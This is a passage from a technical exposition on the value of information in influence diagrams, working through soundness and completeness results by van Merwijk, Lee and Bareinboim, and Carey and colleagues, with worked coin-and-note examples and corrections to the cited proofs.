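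The value of the observation depends on how the payoff weighs the two parts. Suppose a correct bit earns w points instead of one. With the observation, the agent gets 1 + w. Without it, the agent loses something only when the picked position differs from the coin. It can then report the revealed bit for w points, or report the other position and guess the bit for an expected 1 + w/2. The observation is therefore worth w/4 if w is at most 2. If w is larger, it is worth 0.5, because the agent would always report the revealed bit, even if it had picked the wrong position.

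### Any number of decisions

With more decisions, the test at D2 may depend on what the agent does later. If the control path from D2 passes through D3, the agent needs a reason to relay its report at D3 too. Van Merwijk and colleagues track these dependencies with a *tree of systems*. The root is a system for the link under test. Whenever a path in a system enters another decision through an information link, that link gets its own child system. This continues until every such link has one. In the extended note example, the root system for A → D1 has a single child, the system for B → D2, whose information path is B → R ← C → U.

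Every link in the tree must be requisite, because otherwise a child might have no information path. The theorem therefore refers to the reduced diagram. A link that passes the test in the original diagram may depend on a later link that the reduction deletes, as A → D1 does in the unextended remembering version.

Each system then gets its own hidden bits. If its information path is directed, the agent's task is simply to copy the observation. Otherwise the recipe combines the two-bit construction with exclusive-or. Take a system for a link B → D with the information path

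B → R1 ← F → R2 ← C → U,

where F and C are now random strings with one position for each value that B can take. The first collider, R1, is the bit of F at position B. The next collider, R2, is the exclusive-or of F and C, taken position by position. Any further colliders work like R2. The agent has to report position B and the bit of C there.

Suppose B is 1, F is 10 and C is 11, with positions counted from 0. Then R1 is 0, the bit of F at position 1, and R2 is 01. The agent takes the bit of R2 at position 1, which is 1, and computes 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, the bit of C at position 1. At position 0 it doesn't know the bit of F, so the bit of C there remains a fair coin to it. (A reader who consults the paper's appendix should note that the formula for this payoff swaps the string and the position. The proof that uses the formula has them the right way round.)

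### Copying variables without changing the problem

One variable may have to serve several systems. With three decisions in a row, for example, the agent at D3 may have to relay both the message from D1 and its report from D2. A variable can serve two systems at once if its value is a pair, with one component for each system. Van Merwijk and colleagues make this precise by drawing a new diagram in which the components are separate variables, building the model there, and translating it back to the original diagram.

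The translation is a map from the new diagram to the original that sends each copy to the variable it came from. They call it an *ID homomorphism*, where ID stands for influence diagram. It has to satisfy four conditions:

- A copy has the same type as its original, whether chance, decision or utility.
- Every arrow in the new diagram either corresponds to an arrow in the original or joins two copies of the same variable.
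- If the agent sees a variable at a decision in the original, it sees every copy of that variable at every copy of that decision.
- Any two copies of the same decision have an information link between them.

Translating a model back means bundling the copies of each variable into a single variable whose value lists theirs, and adding up the copies of each utility node. The second condition ensures that the bundled variables depend only on their parents in the original diagram. The third ensures that the agent has the same information in both diagrams. An agent making one decision can coordinate the parts of its choice, so the fourth condition requires that if the parts become separate decisions, the agent can see one part when it chooses the next. Under these conditions, each policy in one diagram corresponds to exactly one policy in the other, with the same expected utility.

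It follows that value carries over. Let M′ be the model in the new diagram, in which a copy A′ has positive value for a copy D′, and let M be its translation. Then

V(M without A → D) ≤ V(M′ without A′ → D′) < V(M′) = V(M).

The first step holds because deleting A → D in the original amounts to deleting the links from all copies of A to all copies of D. This deprives the agent of at least as much information as deleting A′ → D′ alone. So A has positive value for D in M.

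The map also preserves solubility, so if the original diagram is soluble, the rest of the proof can work with the new one.

Two operations always satisfy the conditions. The first is to copy or delete variables while keeping all the arrows between those that remain, and to add links between the copies of each chance variable or decision. The second is to remove arrows into chance and utility nodes, since a model of the larger diagram can ignore them. Removing an information link isn't allowed, because it would take away policies that the agent has in the original.

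Van Merwijk and colleagues use these operations to put the tree into a *normal form*. They first give each variable a separate copy for each place it occupies in the tree, except where paths have to meet, such as at the utility node of a system. If an information path starts with an arrow into the observation, as in B ← C → U, they add a copy B′ and reroute the path as B → B′ ← C → U. B can then carry the message from the earlier decision, while B′ reveals the bit. Finally, among the arrows into chance and utility nodes, they remove those that touch the tree but belong to none of its paths, except arrows that touch it only at A or D of the link under test.

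In the extended note example, only U needs copying, because it belongs to both systems. One copy keeps the arrows from A and D2 and gives the payoff for the position. The other keeps the arrows from C and D2 and gives the payoff for the bit. Their sum is the two-part payoff used above.

### Working backwards through the tree

The last step is to prove that the agent can reach the best score only by observing A at D. In the normal form, observations at a decision that come from outside that decision's system and its descendants do not help the agent with the hidden bits. The agent can therefore be sure of the right bit only at the position its observation indicates.

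If the agent performs its task at every decision, it gets full marks in every system. Every optimal policy must therefore get full marks everywhere, with certainty. In the systems that have no children, full marks require the agent to report the position it was given and the correct bit, so it passes on its message faithfully at these decisions. In the systems one level up, messages are then certain to arrive, and the agent has to perform its task at those decisions too. The same argument applies at each level up the tree to D, where the task is to reproduce A. Given the agent's other observations at D, both values of A are equally likely, so the agent can't reliably reproduce A without seeing it. Removing A → D therefore lowers the best score.

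In their appendix, van Merwijk and colleagues phrase the induction differently, and one step is too strong as written. They assume that an agent that departs from its task at a decision is certain to fail the test there, but a guessed bit is right half the time. The table above also shows that the agent can gain by departing from its task at D2, where it gets 1.5 by guessing and 1 by reporting the revealed bit. This can happen only after the agent picks the wrong position at D1, which it never does under an optimal policy when it can see the coin. The theorem still holds because the argument from full marks avoids the problem.

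### Where the proof needs solubility

Solubility first matters when choosing the paths. The recipe must specify how the hidden bits reach the agent's observations. The agent chooses the rule for any decision, so the part of the system that encodes the bits can't contain one, except that the observation itself may be a decision. Solubility guarantees this. If an earlier decision were in that part of the system, its policy node would have an active path to U, given what the agent sees at the later decision, and the diagram would be insoluble. The forgetting version of the note example fails at this step because the note's information path, B ← D1 ← A → U, runs through D1.

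Solubility also makes the tree finite, because any other decision that a system's paths enter is downstream of the system's own decision. Each child therefore has a later decision than its parent.

The third use of solubility is to prevent an earlier decision from passing on hidden bits without the test detecting it. If the agent sees a variable of a system at an earlier decision, then in a soluble diagram it also sees that variable at the system's own decision.

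In the extended note example, suppose the agent can see the whole string C at D1 but not at D2. The diagram is then insoluble, because the path from the policy node through D1 and C to U is active. At D1 the agent can pick position 0 if the two bits are equal and position 1 if they differ. At D2 it can then work out the other bit, which equals the revealed bit if the position is 0 and is its opposite if the position is 1. Since it knows the whole string, it can report the coin's position with the correct bit and get 2 without having seen the coin at D1. Observing the coin at D1, which was worth 0.25 in this model before the change, is therefore worth nothing. This does not settle whether the observation is valuable in some other model, and insoluble diagrams need different constructions.

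### Size, likelihood and particular models

The theorem guarantees a positive value in at least one model but does not determine its size. Multiplying every payoff in the constructed model by 1,000 would also multiply the value by 1,000. Even without rescaling, the value in the extended example ranges from almost 0 to 0.5 as w changes. For a given problem, one has to compute the value from the probabilities and payoffs, which is the subject of *Efficient Value of Information Computation*.

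A surviving link also doesn't mean that the observation is probably valuable, because models in which it has no value aren't rare. When U = A + D, small changes to the payoffs leave the same choice best and the observation worthless.

The constructed models can also be very different from the problem of interest. They use hidden strings with a position for every value of an observation, and translating the copies back gives some variables many possible values. The theorem doesn't guarantee a model in which every variable is binary, or one whose payoffs resemble those of a real task. It also applies to each link separately, so showing the value of two surviving links may require different models.

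For a particular model, the reduction therefore settles whether an observation matters only when it deletes the link.

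## Ruling out value when something important is forgotten

Two of the rules for spotting worthless observations still hold in an insoluble diagram. A decision with no directed path to a utility node needs no observations, and the agent can do without any non-requisite link. The reduction is therefore still the right place to start, but it can keep links from chance variables even when observing those variables has no value in any model.

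It keeps them because d-separation takes account of every policy, including bad ones. Lee and Bareinboim (2020), in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*, show that the two simple rules exactly answer a slightly different question. If every link in a diagram passes both rules, then in some model there is a policy whose expected utility would change if any of the links were removed and the decisions followed their average behaviour instead. That policy need not be optimal, so an observation can pass because a bad policy relies on it, even if the agent always has an equally good policy that ignores it.

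### The agent's own past decisions

The smallest example is again the diagram with arrows D1 → D2, D1 → U and D2 → U. The link D1 → D2 is requisite but has no value, because the agent sees nothing at D1 and can fix both choices in advance.

Suppose that U is 1 if the two choices match and 0 otherwise. The agent can plan to choose 1 both times, which gives U = 1 without memory. Memory would be useful if the agent tossed a coin to make its first choice, because it would raise the probability of a match from one half to 1, but the agent has no reason to toss a coin.

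The link only looked useful because of policies that randomise, which the agent never needs. To prove a link worthless, it is enough to find a policy without the link that does as well as a best deterministic policy that uses it. The proof can then rely on independencies that hold under deterministic policies, even if they fail when the agent randomises.

A set of known variables *implies* a decision if, under a deterministic policy, one can work out the decision from them. Write ⌈W⌉ for a set W together with all the decisions it implies. The procedure for finding it is short:

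1. Start with W.
2. Add every decision whose observations are all in the set. A decision without observations qualifies immediately.
3. Repeat the second step until no further decision qualifies.

In the forgetting version of the note example, ⌈{A}⌉ is {A, D1}, since someone who knows the coin and the agent's writing rule knows what the agent chose to write. The procedure cannot add D2, because D2 depends on the note B, which is not in the set. It never adds chance variables, so it leaves B out even if B is a perfect copy of D1 in the model, because the graph doesn't show that. If the note is also known, D2 can be added, so ⌈{A, B}⌉ contains all four variables.

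Lee and Bareinboim, following work by Geiger, Verma and Pearl from 1990, use these enlarged sets in place of the usual ones when testing for d-separation. The test for a single link A → D becomes

A ⊥ U(D) | ⌈D and the agent's other observations at D⌉,

where a variable that is already in the set counts as separated. In the small diagram, ⌈{D2}⌉ is {D1, D2}. It already contains D1, so the link D1 → D2 can go.

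The enlarged test also rules out value for chance variables that only carry information about a past decision. Adding an arrow D1 → U to the remembering version of the note example lets the payoff depend on what the agent chose to write. For instance, the agent might have to say at D2 whether it wrote the truth. This diagram is insoluble, and the note is requisite because of the path B ← D1 → U. But the agent remembers the coin, and ⌈{A, D2}⌉ contains D1, which blocks that path. An agent that always writes the truth can say so without looking at the note. Lee and Bareinboim give an example of the same form.

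More generally, if the agent sees at D2 everything it saw at D1, it has no use for a memory of D1 itself. Lee and Bareinboim also prove that, for agents that remember less, replacing the memory of a decision with memories of everything the agent saw when making it never lowers the best expected utility. If the agent can't have those other memories, this result gives only an upper bound on its best expected utility. If the agent sees the coin at D1 but not at D2, what it sees at D2 does not determine D1, and remembering D1 may well be valuable.

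These conclusions assume that the agent carries out its choices without error. If it might make an error, the diagram needs a chance variable B for what the agent actually did, with the arrows D1 → B, B → D2, B → U and D2 → U. No decision rule determines B, so the test keeps B → D2. In the extreme case where B is a fair coin flip regardless of the agent's choice, and U is 1 if D2 matches B and 0 otherwise, seeing B is worth 0.5.

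### Observations that only help the agent coordinate

Implied decisions don't cover every case. Suppose the agent sees the same coin A at two decisions, D1 and D2, which both affect U, and the coin has no other effect. The arrows are A → D1, A → D2, D1 → U and D2 → U. Neither decision is implied, because each depends on the coin. Each link from the coin is requisite as long as the other is there, because the coin is informative about D1 when the agent makes D2, and about D2 when the agent makes D1.

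Yet both links are worthless. For any deterministic policy, let g(a) be its expected utility when the coin shows a. The overall expected utility is an average of g(heads) and g(tails), so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If g(heads) is larger, the agent can act at both decisions as if the coin had come up heads, whatever it really shows, and do at least as well. The coin could only help the agent coordinate its two decisions, and the agent can coordinate them just as well by planning ahead.

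The same idea works when the agent also has useful observations. In one of Lee and Bareinboim's examples, the two decisions share an irrelevant observation, and each also has another observation of its own. The agent can fix the shared observation at its best value, as before. In another example, the shared observation depends on a relevant variable that the agent sees at both decisions. For each value of that variable, the agent then picks a separate stand-in for the shared observation. This also works if the arrow runs the other way, from the shared observation to the variable.

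### The general criterion

Lee and Bareinboim combine the two ideas into one criterion. For a fixed set of decisions, it tests whether the agent can give up several observations at once. Their setting is broader than the one here because their agent also chooses which variables to control. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) return to that choice in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*.

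It applies to a diagram with a single utility node after the simple rules have done their work. (One can merge several utility nodes into one that holds their sum, but it is better to run the reduction first. After merging, an observation may look relevant to a decision only because it predicts a part of the sum that the decision can't affect.)

To use the criterion, one chooses:

- T, the decisions at which the agent is to give up observations;
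- K, the observations it keeps at those decisions, apart from any that are themselves in T;
- Z, the variables it gives up, which must include all its remaining observations at those decisions and may include other variables;
- H, a set of hidden background variables, which may be empty;
- an order for all the variables in T, K and Z.

Three conditions must hold. Carey and colleagues number them I to III and together call them *LB-factorizability*, after Lee and Bareinboim. The names of the individual conditions are added here for convenience.

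The *payoff condition* requires the policy nodes of the decisions in T to be d-separated from U given ⌈T ∪ K⌉. This means that once those decisions and the kept observations are known, utility doesn't depend on which rules produced the decisions.

The *observation condition* requires each variable in K to be d-separated from the policy nodes of the decisions in T that come before it, from the variables in Z that come before it, and from H. The conditioning set is ⌈the members of T and K that come before it⌉. This lets the agent replace the variables in Z with stand-ins without disturbing the observations it keeps.

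The *ordering condition* requires that everything the agent sees at a decision in T comes before that decision in the order, and that nothing downstream of the decision comes before it. This guarantees that each decision rule depends only on what the agent sees there.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of an optimal deterministic policy splits into two parts:

E[U] = Σ u · Q(u, k; t) · Σ P(h) · ∏ P(z | earlier variables, h) · ∏ δ(d | what the agent sees at d).

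The outer sum runs over the values of U, K and T, and the inner sum over those of H and Z. The first product has a factor for each variable in Z, and the second has one for each decision in T. Q(u, k; t) is the probability of u and k when one sets the decisions in T to t and leaves the agent's other rules unchanged. Since Q doesn't depend on z or h, the variables in Z matter only through the decisions in T.

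That is not enough to remove them, because the agent must also be able to choose the stand-ins from what it still sees. The *fix condition* ensures that it can. To check it, the test first lists, for each variable in Z, the smallest set of earlier variables and members of H that its probabilities depend on. Then, for each decision D in T, it starts with the set of observations that the agent keeps at D. It repeatedly adds every decision that the set implies and every variable in Z whose list, ignoring members of H, is already in the set. The condition holds if, for every D in T, the final set contains everything the agent originally saw at D.

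If all four conditions hold, removing every link from Z to T leaves the best expected utility unchanged in every model. The proof replaces averages with maxima, one at a time. The agent first fixes the hidden variables at their best values, then works through Z in order, setting each variable to its best possible value given what is already fixed or known. The fix condition ensures that the agent can work out whichever of these values it needs at each decision without using information from the removed links.

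### Applying it to the remembered decision

The test for D1 → D2 in the small diagram uses T = {D2}, Z = {D1}, empty sets for K and H, and an ordering that places D1 before D2.

The payoff condition holds because the enlarged set ⌈{D2}⌉ is {D1, D2}, which blocks both paths from the policy node Π2 to U. Knowing D2 blocks Π2 → D2 → U, and knowing D1 blocks Π2 → D2 ← D1 → U. Without the enlargement, the set would contain only D2 and the path through D1 would be active, so the condition would fail. The observation condition holds because K is empty. The ordering condition holds because D1, the only thing the agent sees at D2, comes first and is not downstream of D2.

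For the fix condition, one starts with the empty set because the agent keeps no observations at D2. D1 has no observations, so it is implied and joins the set. The set then contains everything the agent saw at D2, so the link has no value. If the original plan was to choose d1* and then follow δ2(d2 | d1), the agent can instead use the fixed rule δ2(d2 | d1*), which does not require observing D1.

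### An example that needs the whole criterion

The following diagram, adapted from one of Lee and Bareinboim's, is a variation on the note example. At D1 the agent sees a signal S instead of the coin. The note B may depend on D1, the signal and the coin. At D2 the agent sees the coin A and the note, and the payoff depends on the coin and both decisions. The arrows are

The graph has the edges S → D1, S → B, D1 → B, A → B, A → D2, B → D2, A → U, D1 → U and D2 → U.

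The diagram is insoluble, and all three information links are requisite. The signal is connected to utility through S → B → D2 → U, the note through B ← D1 → U, and the coin through A → U. The single-link test with implied decisions doesn't remove any of them either, because the agent can't work out D1 without the signal.

Now let T be {D1, D2}, K be {A} and Z be {S, B}, with H empty and the order S, A, D1, B, D2. The payoff condition holds because T and K together contain all the parents of U, so every path to U is blocked by a known variable. The observation condition concerns only the coin A, and the only variable before it is the signal S. The condition holds because A and S are independent, since every path between them contains a collider and nothing is known. The ordering condition holds because S comes before D1, A and B come before D2, and nothing downstream of either decision comes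 before that decision in the order.

The fix condition requires a separate check for each decision. The signal depends on nothing, and the note depends on A, S and D1.

| Decision | Observations kept | Added, in order | Original observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | none | S, then D1 | S |
| D2 | A | S, then D1, then B | A, B |

In both rows the final set contains all the original observations, so the agent can give up both the signal and the note, and needs only the coin at D2.

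The algebra follows the same order. With deterministic rules, and with U(a, d1, d2) for the expected payoff given the three parents, the original policy earns

Σ P(s) Σ P(a) Σ P(b | a, s, δ1(s)) · U(a, δ1(s), δ2(a, b)).

Choose the signal s* for which the rest of the expression is largest, and let d1* = δ1(s*). The result is at most

Σ P(a) Σ P(b | a, s*, d1*) · U(a, d1*, δ2(a, b)).

Then, for each value of the coin, choose the note b*(a) for which the payoff is largest. The expression is at most

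Σ P(a) · U(a, d1*, δ2(a, b*(a))),

which is the expected utility of an agent that always chooses d1* and then decides from the coin alone.

For example, let S be a fair coin, let the note copy D1, and let U be 1 if D2 equals A ⊕ D1. The agent could copy the signal at D1 and choose A ⊕ B at D2, for an expected utility of 1. With s* = 0, the construction gives d1* = 0 and a stand-in note that always reads 0, so the agent chooses A at D2 and again gets an expected utility of 1.

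Trying the decisions one at a time would have failed here. With T = {D1}, the path Π1 → D1 ← S → B → D2 → U violates the payoff condition, and with T = {D2}, the path Π2 → D2 ← B ← D1 → U violates it. When an active path runs through another decision, adding that decision to T and trying again may work.

### Where the conditions fail

In the forgetting version of the note example, the note is worth 0.5, so no choice of sets can satisfy the criterion. Suppose we try to remove the note and keep the coin at D1, with T = {D1, D2}, K = {A}, Z = {B} and the order A, D1, B, D2. The payoff, observation and ordering conditions hold, but the fix condition fails at D2. The agent would have no observations left at D2, so it couldn't work out D1 or choose a stand-in for the note that agrees with the coin.

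The payoff condition rules out moving the coin from K to Z so that the agent could fix it as well. The coin affects utility directly, so once A is no longer known, the path Π1 → D1 ← A → U violates the condition. The agent could pretend that the coin came up heads if the coin were irrelevant, but here it has to guess the outcome.

### Hidden variables and larger diagrams

So far H has been empty. It is needed when observations that the agent gives up have a common cause that the agent never sees. Lee and Bareinboim's largest example has four decisions in two pairs, and the payoff depends on all four and on two observations, A1 and A2. At each decision in the first pair, the agent sees A1 and a variable B1 that depends on A1. At the second decision, it also sees a variable that depends on B1 and the first decision. The other pair has the same structure, with A2 and B2. The example has ten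 information links.

Suppose B1 and B2 have a hidden common cause. If H is empty and B1 comes first in the order, then B2 depends on B1 as well as on A2. At the second pair of decisions the agent doesn't see A1, so it can't choose the stand-in for B1 that B2 requires. If the common cause is in H, the agent fixes it first. B2 then depends only on A2 and the common cause, so the obstacle disappears. The criterion reduces the ten links to four, one from A1 or A2 to each decision. Lee and Bareinboim note that this holds even if hidden causes connect all four of the discarded variables.

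They also give a model meant to show that all four remaining links are needed, but it doesn't show this. A1 and A2 each consist of two random bits, each decision is a single bit, and U is 1 if the sum of all eight bits is even. One decision in each pair can make the sum for its pair even while the other always chooses 0, so the agent can get a utility of 1 with only two links. The claim is still correct. If U is instead 1 only when each of the four decisions equals a different, prescribed random bit, then losing any one link lowers the best expected utility from 1 to 0.5.

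### How much the criterion settles

The criterion is sound, and adding it to the simple rules makes them strictly stronger, as the small diagram shows. In July 2024, Carey and colleagues described its completeness as an open question, though they proved part of the converse.

The conditions are easy to check for given sets and a given order, but if they fail, a different choice of sets or order might still satisfy them. To screen all the possible combinations of decisions and observations, Lee and Bareinboim suggest only brute force, which quickly becomes slow as the diagram grows. Even if an exhaustive search finds no suitable choice, this does not show that the observation can be valuable. Showing that requires a model in which the agent does worse without it.

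## Showing value when something important is forgotten, and where the proofs stop

In a variant of the forgetting version of the note example, there is no note, and the agent remembers what it chose at D1. It sees the coin A at D1. At D2 it sees only its earlier choice and has to match the coin. The arrows are A → D1, D1 → D2, A → U and D2 → U. The agent can record the coin in its first choice and copy that choice at D2, for an expected utility of 1. Without the arrow D1 → D2 it has to guess and gets 0.5, so remembering its first choice raises its expected utility by 0.5.

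Carey and colleagues use this diagram to show what the earlier results leave out. The diagram is insoluble because there is an active path whichever decision comes first. With D1 first, the path Π1 → D1 ← A → U is active because the agent knows D1 but not the coin. With D2 first, the path Π2 → D2 → U is active. The theorem of van Merwijk and colleagues therefore doesn't apply, and it wouldn't cover a link from a decision anyway. Lee and Bareinboim's criterion doesn't justify removing the link, because the path Π2 → D2 ← D1 ← A → U violates the payoff condition. The coin-matching model shows that the link can be valuable here, and the hard part is finding such a model for every diagram of this kind.

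### Two models for a remembered decision

The recipes so far start from an information path, and a remembered decision may have several. Suppose we add an arrow D1 → U to the diagram above. Two paths now connect D1 with U without passing through D2, and they suggest different models:

- The path D1 → U suggests a payoff of 1 if D2 equals D1. As before, the agent can fix both choices in advance, so the memory is worthless.
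- The path D1 ← A → U suggests a payoff of 1 if D2 equals the coin. The agent saw the coin only at D1, so its first choice is the only record of it, and remembering that choice is worth 0.5.

The graph is the same in both models, and the recipe for single decisions does not determine which path to use. In the first model, the agent needs to know something it controls, which a deterministic policy already fixes. In the second, it needs to know the outcome of a random event.

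A model for a remembered decision should therefore use a path that starts with an arrow *into* that decision. The arrow must come from a chance variable that the agent sees only at that decision, because otherwise the remembered decision could be implied.

If we keep D1 → U but remove A → U, there is no suitable path. The coin is then irrelevant to utility once D1 is known, so the link A → D1 is non-requisite and the reduction deletes it. Without that link, D1 has no observations left, so it is an implied decision and remembering it has no value either.

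### The theorem and its conditions

Carey and colleagues' main result, Theorem 8, covers diagrams with one utility node U that meet three conditions. The paper labels the conditions A, B and C, but they are given names below to avoid confusion with the variables.

- *Control condition* (A): every decision has a directed path to U.
- *Information condition* (B): every information link is requisite.
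- *Hidden-route condition* (C): for every information link X → D, the policy node of D is d-connected to U given ⌈S⌉. The set S contains all the decisions and everything the agent sees at any of them, except X. If X is itself a decision, S also leaves out anything that the agent sees only at X.

If all three hold, then every information link in the diagram has positive value in some model, including the links from earlier decisions. (One sentence in the paper's overview describes such a diagram as "incompatible with materiality", but the theorem shows the opposite.)

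The first two conditions are necessary, because a link that violates either of them is worthless. The third requires X to be informative about U even for someone who already knows the agent's other choices and observations. This is because an active path from the policy node of D has to enter D and leave through one of D's observations. All of those except X are in S, so the path has to continue through X. From there, it can pass through a chain or a fork only if the middle variable is not in ⌈S⌉, and ⌈S⌉ contains the other decisions and nearly everything the agent sees.

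The hidden-route condition is closely connected to Lee and Bareinboim's criterion. It holds for a link X → D when the payoff condition fails at D's policy node, if T contains all the decisions (except X, if X is one) and the agent gives up only X. Carey and colleagues therefore describe their result as showing that the payoff condition is necessary for ruling out value, but it shows this only for diagrams in which the payoff condition fails in this way for every link.

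The theorem requires all the links to meet the conditions because, as in soluble diagrams, the agent's reason to relay a message at a later decision must come from that decision's own information path. If even one link doesn't meet them, the theorem is inconclusive for all of the links.

In the coin-matching diagram at the start of this section, both links pass. For D1 → D2, S leaves out D1 and the coin, which the agent sees only at D1, so S = {D2}. The path Π2 → D2 ← D1 ← A → U is active. For A → D1, S = {D1, D2}, and the path Π1 → D1 ← A → U is active. The theorem also covers some soluble diagrams, such as the extended note example with the clue R.

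If a diagram has several utility nodes, one can reduce the diagram and then merge the nodes, as with Lee and Bareinboim's criterion. Applying the theorem may still wrongly indicate that a variable can have value, because a merged node allows payoffs that the separate nodes do not.

### The note example fails a condition

In the forgetting version of the note example, the first two conditions hold. For the link B → D2, the set S contains both decisions and the coin, so ⌈S⌉ is {A, D1, D2}. Two paths lead from Π2 to U:

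- Π2 → D2 → U, which D2 blocks;
- Π2 → D2 ← B ← D1 ← A → U, which D1 and A both block.

The hidden-route condition therefore fails, although the note is worth 0.5. The three conditions together are sufficient for value but not necessary. The other link, A → D1, meets the hidden-route condition, but the theorem can't be used for it either, because the note's link fails that condition.

Comparing this with other small examples shows how little a failure means:

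| Diagram | Link | ⌈S⌉ | Hidden-route condition | Can the link be valuable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent matches a coin by remembering D1 | D1 → D2 | {D2} | holds | yes |
| the agent remembers D1 but saw nothing there | D1 → D2 | {D1, D2} | fails | no |
| the agent sees the same irrelevant coin at D1 and D2 | A → D1 | {D1, D2} | fails | no |
| forgetting version of the note example | B → D2 | {A, D1, D2} | fails | yes |

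The first and last rows differ only in the note. If the note copies D1 exactly, the agent faces the same problem in both rows: it records the coin, later reads the record, and guesses. But S leaves out D1 and the coin when the agent remembers D1, whereas it leaves out only the note when the agent reads a note, so D1 and the coin block the path. The theorem therefore applies only to the smaller diagram, even though a model for that diagram is easy to turn into one for the larger diagram by letting the note copy D1.

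The theorem does not cover this case because it applies only when the payoff condition fails. The earlier attempt to give up the note met that condition and failed only the fix condition.

### Leaving too little room for the answer

The models for soluble diagrams can fail in insoluble ones because an earlier decision may be able to work out the answer and pass it on. Carey and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram in which the agent makes two decisions. The coin A and a hidden variable C both affect a clue R. At D1 the agent sees the coin and the clue. At D2 it sees the coin and its choice at D1, and the payoff depends on D2 and C. The arrows are

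The graph has the edges A → R, C → R, A → D1, R → D1, A → D2, D1 → D2, C → U and D2 → U.

This diagram is insoluble but meets all three conditions, so seeing the coin at D2 must be valuable in some model. The exclusive-or recipe doesn't produce such a model. It makes the coin A and the variable C fair bits, sets R = A ⊕ C, and pays 1 if D2 equals C. The agent sees both A and R at D1, so it can compute C there and set D1 = C. At D2 it only has to copy D1, so seeing the coin again is worth nothing. The coin would help at D2 if the agent had passed on only the clue R.

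The repair reuses the two-bit string C from the extended note example, so that the answer is too large to encode in D1. R is now the bit of C at the position given by the coin, and the agent can choose only 0 or 1 at D1. At D2 it again reports a position and a bit, and the payoff is 1 if C has that bit at that position.

If the agent sees the coin at D2, it can pass on the clue at D1 and then report the coin's position together with the clue, for an expected utility of 1. If it doesn't see the coin at D2, it has only the single bit from D1, so it can make at most two different reports. There are four equally likely combinations of coin and clue. Each report is certain to be true for only one of them, and for the other combinations the agent can do no better than chance. Its best expected utility is therefore

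(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75,

and seeing the coin at D2 is worth 0.25. The agent can reach 0.75 by passing on the clue and always reporting position 0. If D1 had four options instead of two, the agent could pass on both the coin and the clue, and the link would again be worth nothing.

### Consistent and compatible reports

In this model, the graph has no arrow A → U, so the payoff can't depend directly on the coin, and the agent could get 1 for a true report about the wrong position. Carey and colleagues call a report *compatible* if it is true of the hidden string, and *consistent* if it also names the position that the observation indicates. For example, if the coin is 0 and C is 01, the reports (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both compatible, but only (0, 0) is consistent.

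The payoff depends only on whether the report is compatible, but an agent must be consistent to guarantee the full payoff. Suppose the coin is 0, C is 01, and the agent reports (1, 1). If C had been 00, the coin and the clue would not have changed, so the agent would have made the same report, and it would have been false. Both strings are possible, so the agent sometimes loses. To avoid this, its report must name the coin's position, even though the payoff doesn't refer to the coin.

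The same idea works for an information path with more colliders, such as

A → R1 ← C1 → R2 ← C2 → U.

Here the hidden strings get longer along the path. If A is one bit, C1 has two bits and C2 has four. The first clue, R1, is the bit of C1 at position A. The second, R2, is the bit of C2 at the position C1 gives when read as a binary number. Positions are counted from 0 on the left. For example, if A is 1, C1 is 10 and C2 is 0010, then R1 is 0. Since 10 is binary for two, R2 is the bit of C2 at position 2, which is 1. The consistent report is A followed by the two clues, which is (1, 0, 1).

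The payoff depends only on the report and on C2. It is 1 if *some* values of A and C1 would have led to this report, and 0 otherwise. For the report (1, 0, 1), C1 must have a 0 at position 1, so it could be 00 or 10. C2 must then have a 1 at position 0 or position 2. It has one at position 2, so the payoff is 1. For the report (0, 0, 1), C1 must have a 0 at position 0, so it could be 00 or 01. C2 must then have a 1 at position 0 or position 1, but it has a 0 at both, so the payoff is 0.

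A wrong report can pass by luck, but Carey and colleagues prove that none is certain to pass. For any wrong report, some choice of hidden strings leaves all the clues unchanged and makes the report incompatible. Under an optimal policy, the report is therefore consistent with probability 1.

In the models for soluble diagrams, only the first clue was a single bit and later clues were whole strings, but here every clue is a single bit, however long the hidden strings are. In an insoluble diagram, the agent may see clues at various decisions and try to use them to get the message through by another route, and single-bit clues leave it little room to do so.

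### How long the strings have to be

The general construction starts the control path with a random message of k bits, where k is large. A single fair bit would not always be enough, because an agent that loses the link under test may have other observations at the same decision, each able to carry a bit or more.

Let b be the largest number of observations at any decision, and let c be the largest number of the construction's paths that run through any one variable. The agent's other observations at D then carry at most bc bits in total. The proof considers what comes after D on the control path:

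- If a chance variable comes next, D itself has to reproduce the k-bit message. The agent can't do this from bc bits if k is larger than bc.
- If another decision comes next, the agent may see a string of at least 2^k bits at D and have to pass on the one bit at the position that the message gives. Without the message it doesn't know which bit to pass on, and its choice at D has room for only k + c bits, which is too few for the whole string.

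Carey and colleagues choose the smallest k for which 2^k > (k + c)bc, but this isn't always enough. With b = 4 and c = 5, for example, it gives k = 9, although the other observations could carry 20 bits. The second argument also has to allow for the fact that the agent can choose differently at D for each combination of its other observations, and there may be 2^(bc) such combinations. The two counts work if k instead satisfies

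2^k > (k + c) · 2^(bc).

Some k always satisfies the inequality, because the left side grows much faster than the right, and this k is also larger than bc. The strings just need to be longer than the paper states.

### When the agent hides the answer in its own choices

The hidden-route condition excludes diagrams in which the information path runs through a chain or fork that the agent sees at some other decision. In the earlier theorem, solubility ruled out this problem. Carey and colleagues describe one diagram where they can get around the problem and another where they can't.

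In the first, C is a string of two fair bits and B is a copy of the coin A. At D1 the agent sees the coin and the whole string. At D2 it sees the coin, its choice at D1, and the copy. The payoff U depends on the string, the copy and D2. The link under test is A → D2. The hidden-route condition fails because the paths from the coin to U run through the copy or the string, and the agent sees the copy at D2 and the string at D1.

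If one applies the usual construction here, D1 has to carry the coin for one path and a bit of the string for another. The agent can then read the coin from its earlier choice, so it doesn't need to see it at D2. Carey and colleagues therefore hide the coin from D2's other observations. They give D1 room for only one bit, and they make the copy wrong 1% of the time. At D2 the agent reports a position i and a bit j, and the payoff is

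U = 10 · [the bit of C at position i is j] + [i = B].

The second part is there because the agent sees the whole string at D1. Without it, the agent could decide in advance to use position 0 every time, and the coin would be irrelevant. The main options are:

| Does the agent see the coin at D2? | Position it reports | Expected points for the bit | Expected points for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
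| yes | the coin | 10 | 0.99 | 10.99 |
| no | the copy | 9.95 | 1 | 10.95 |
| no | always 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

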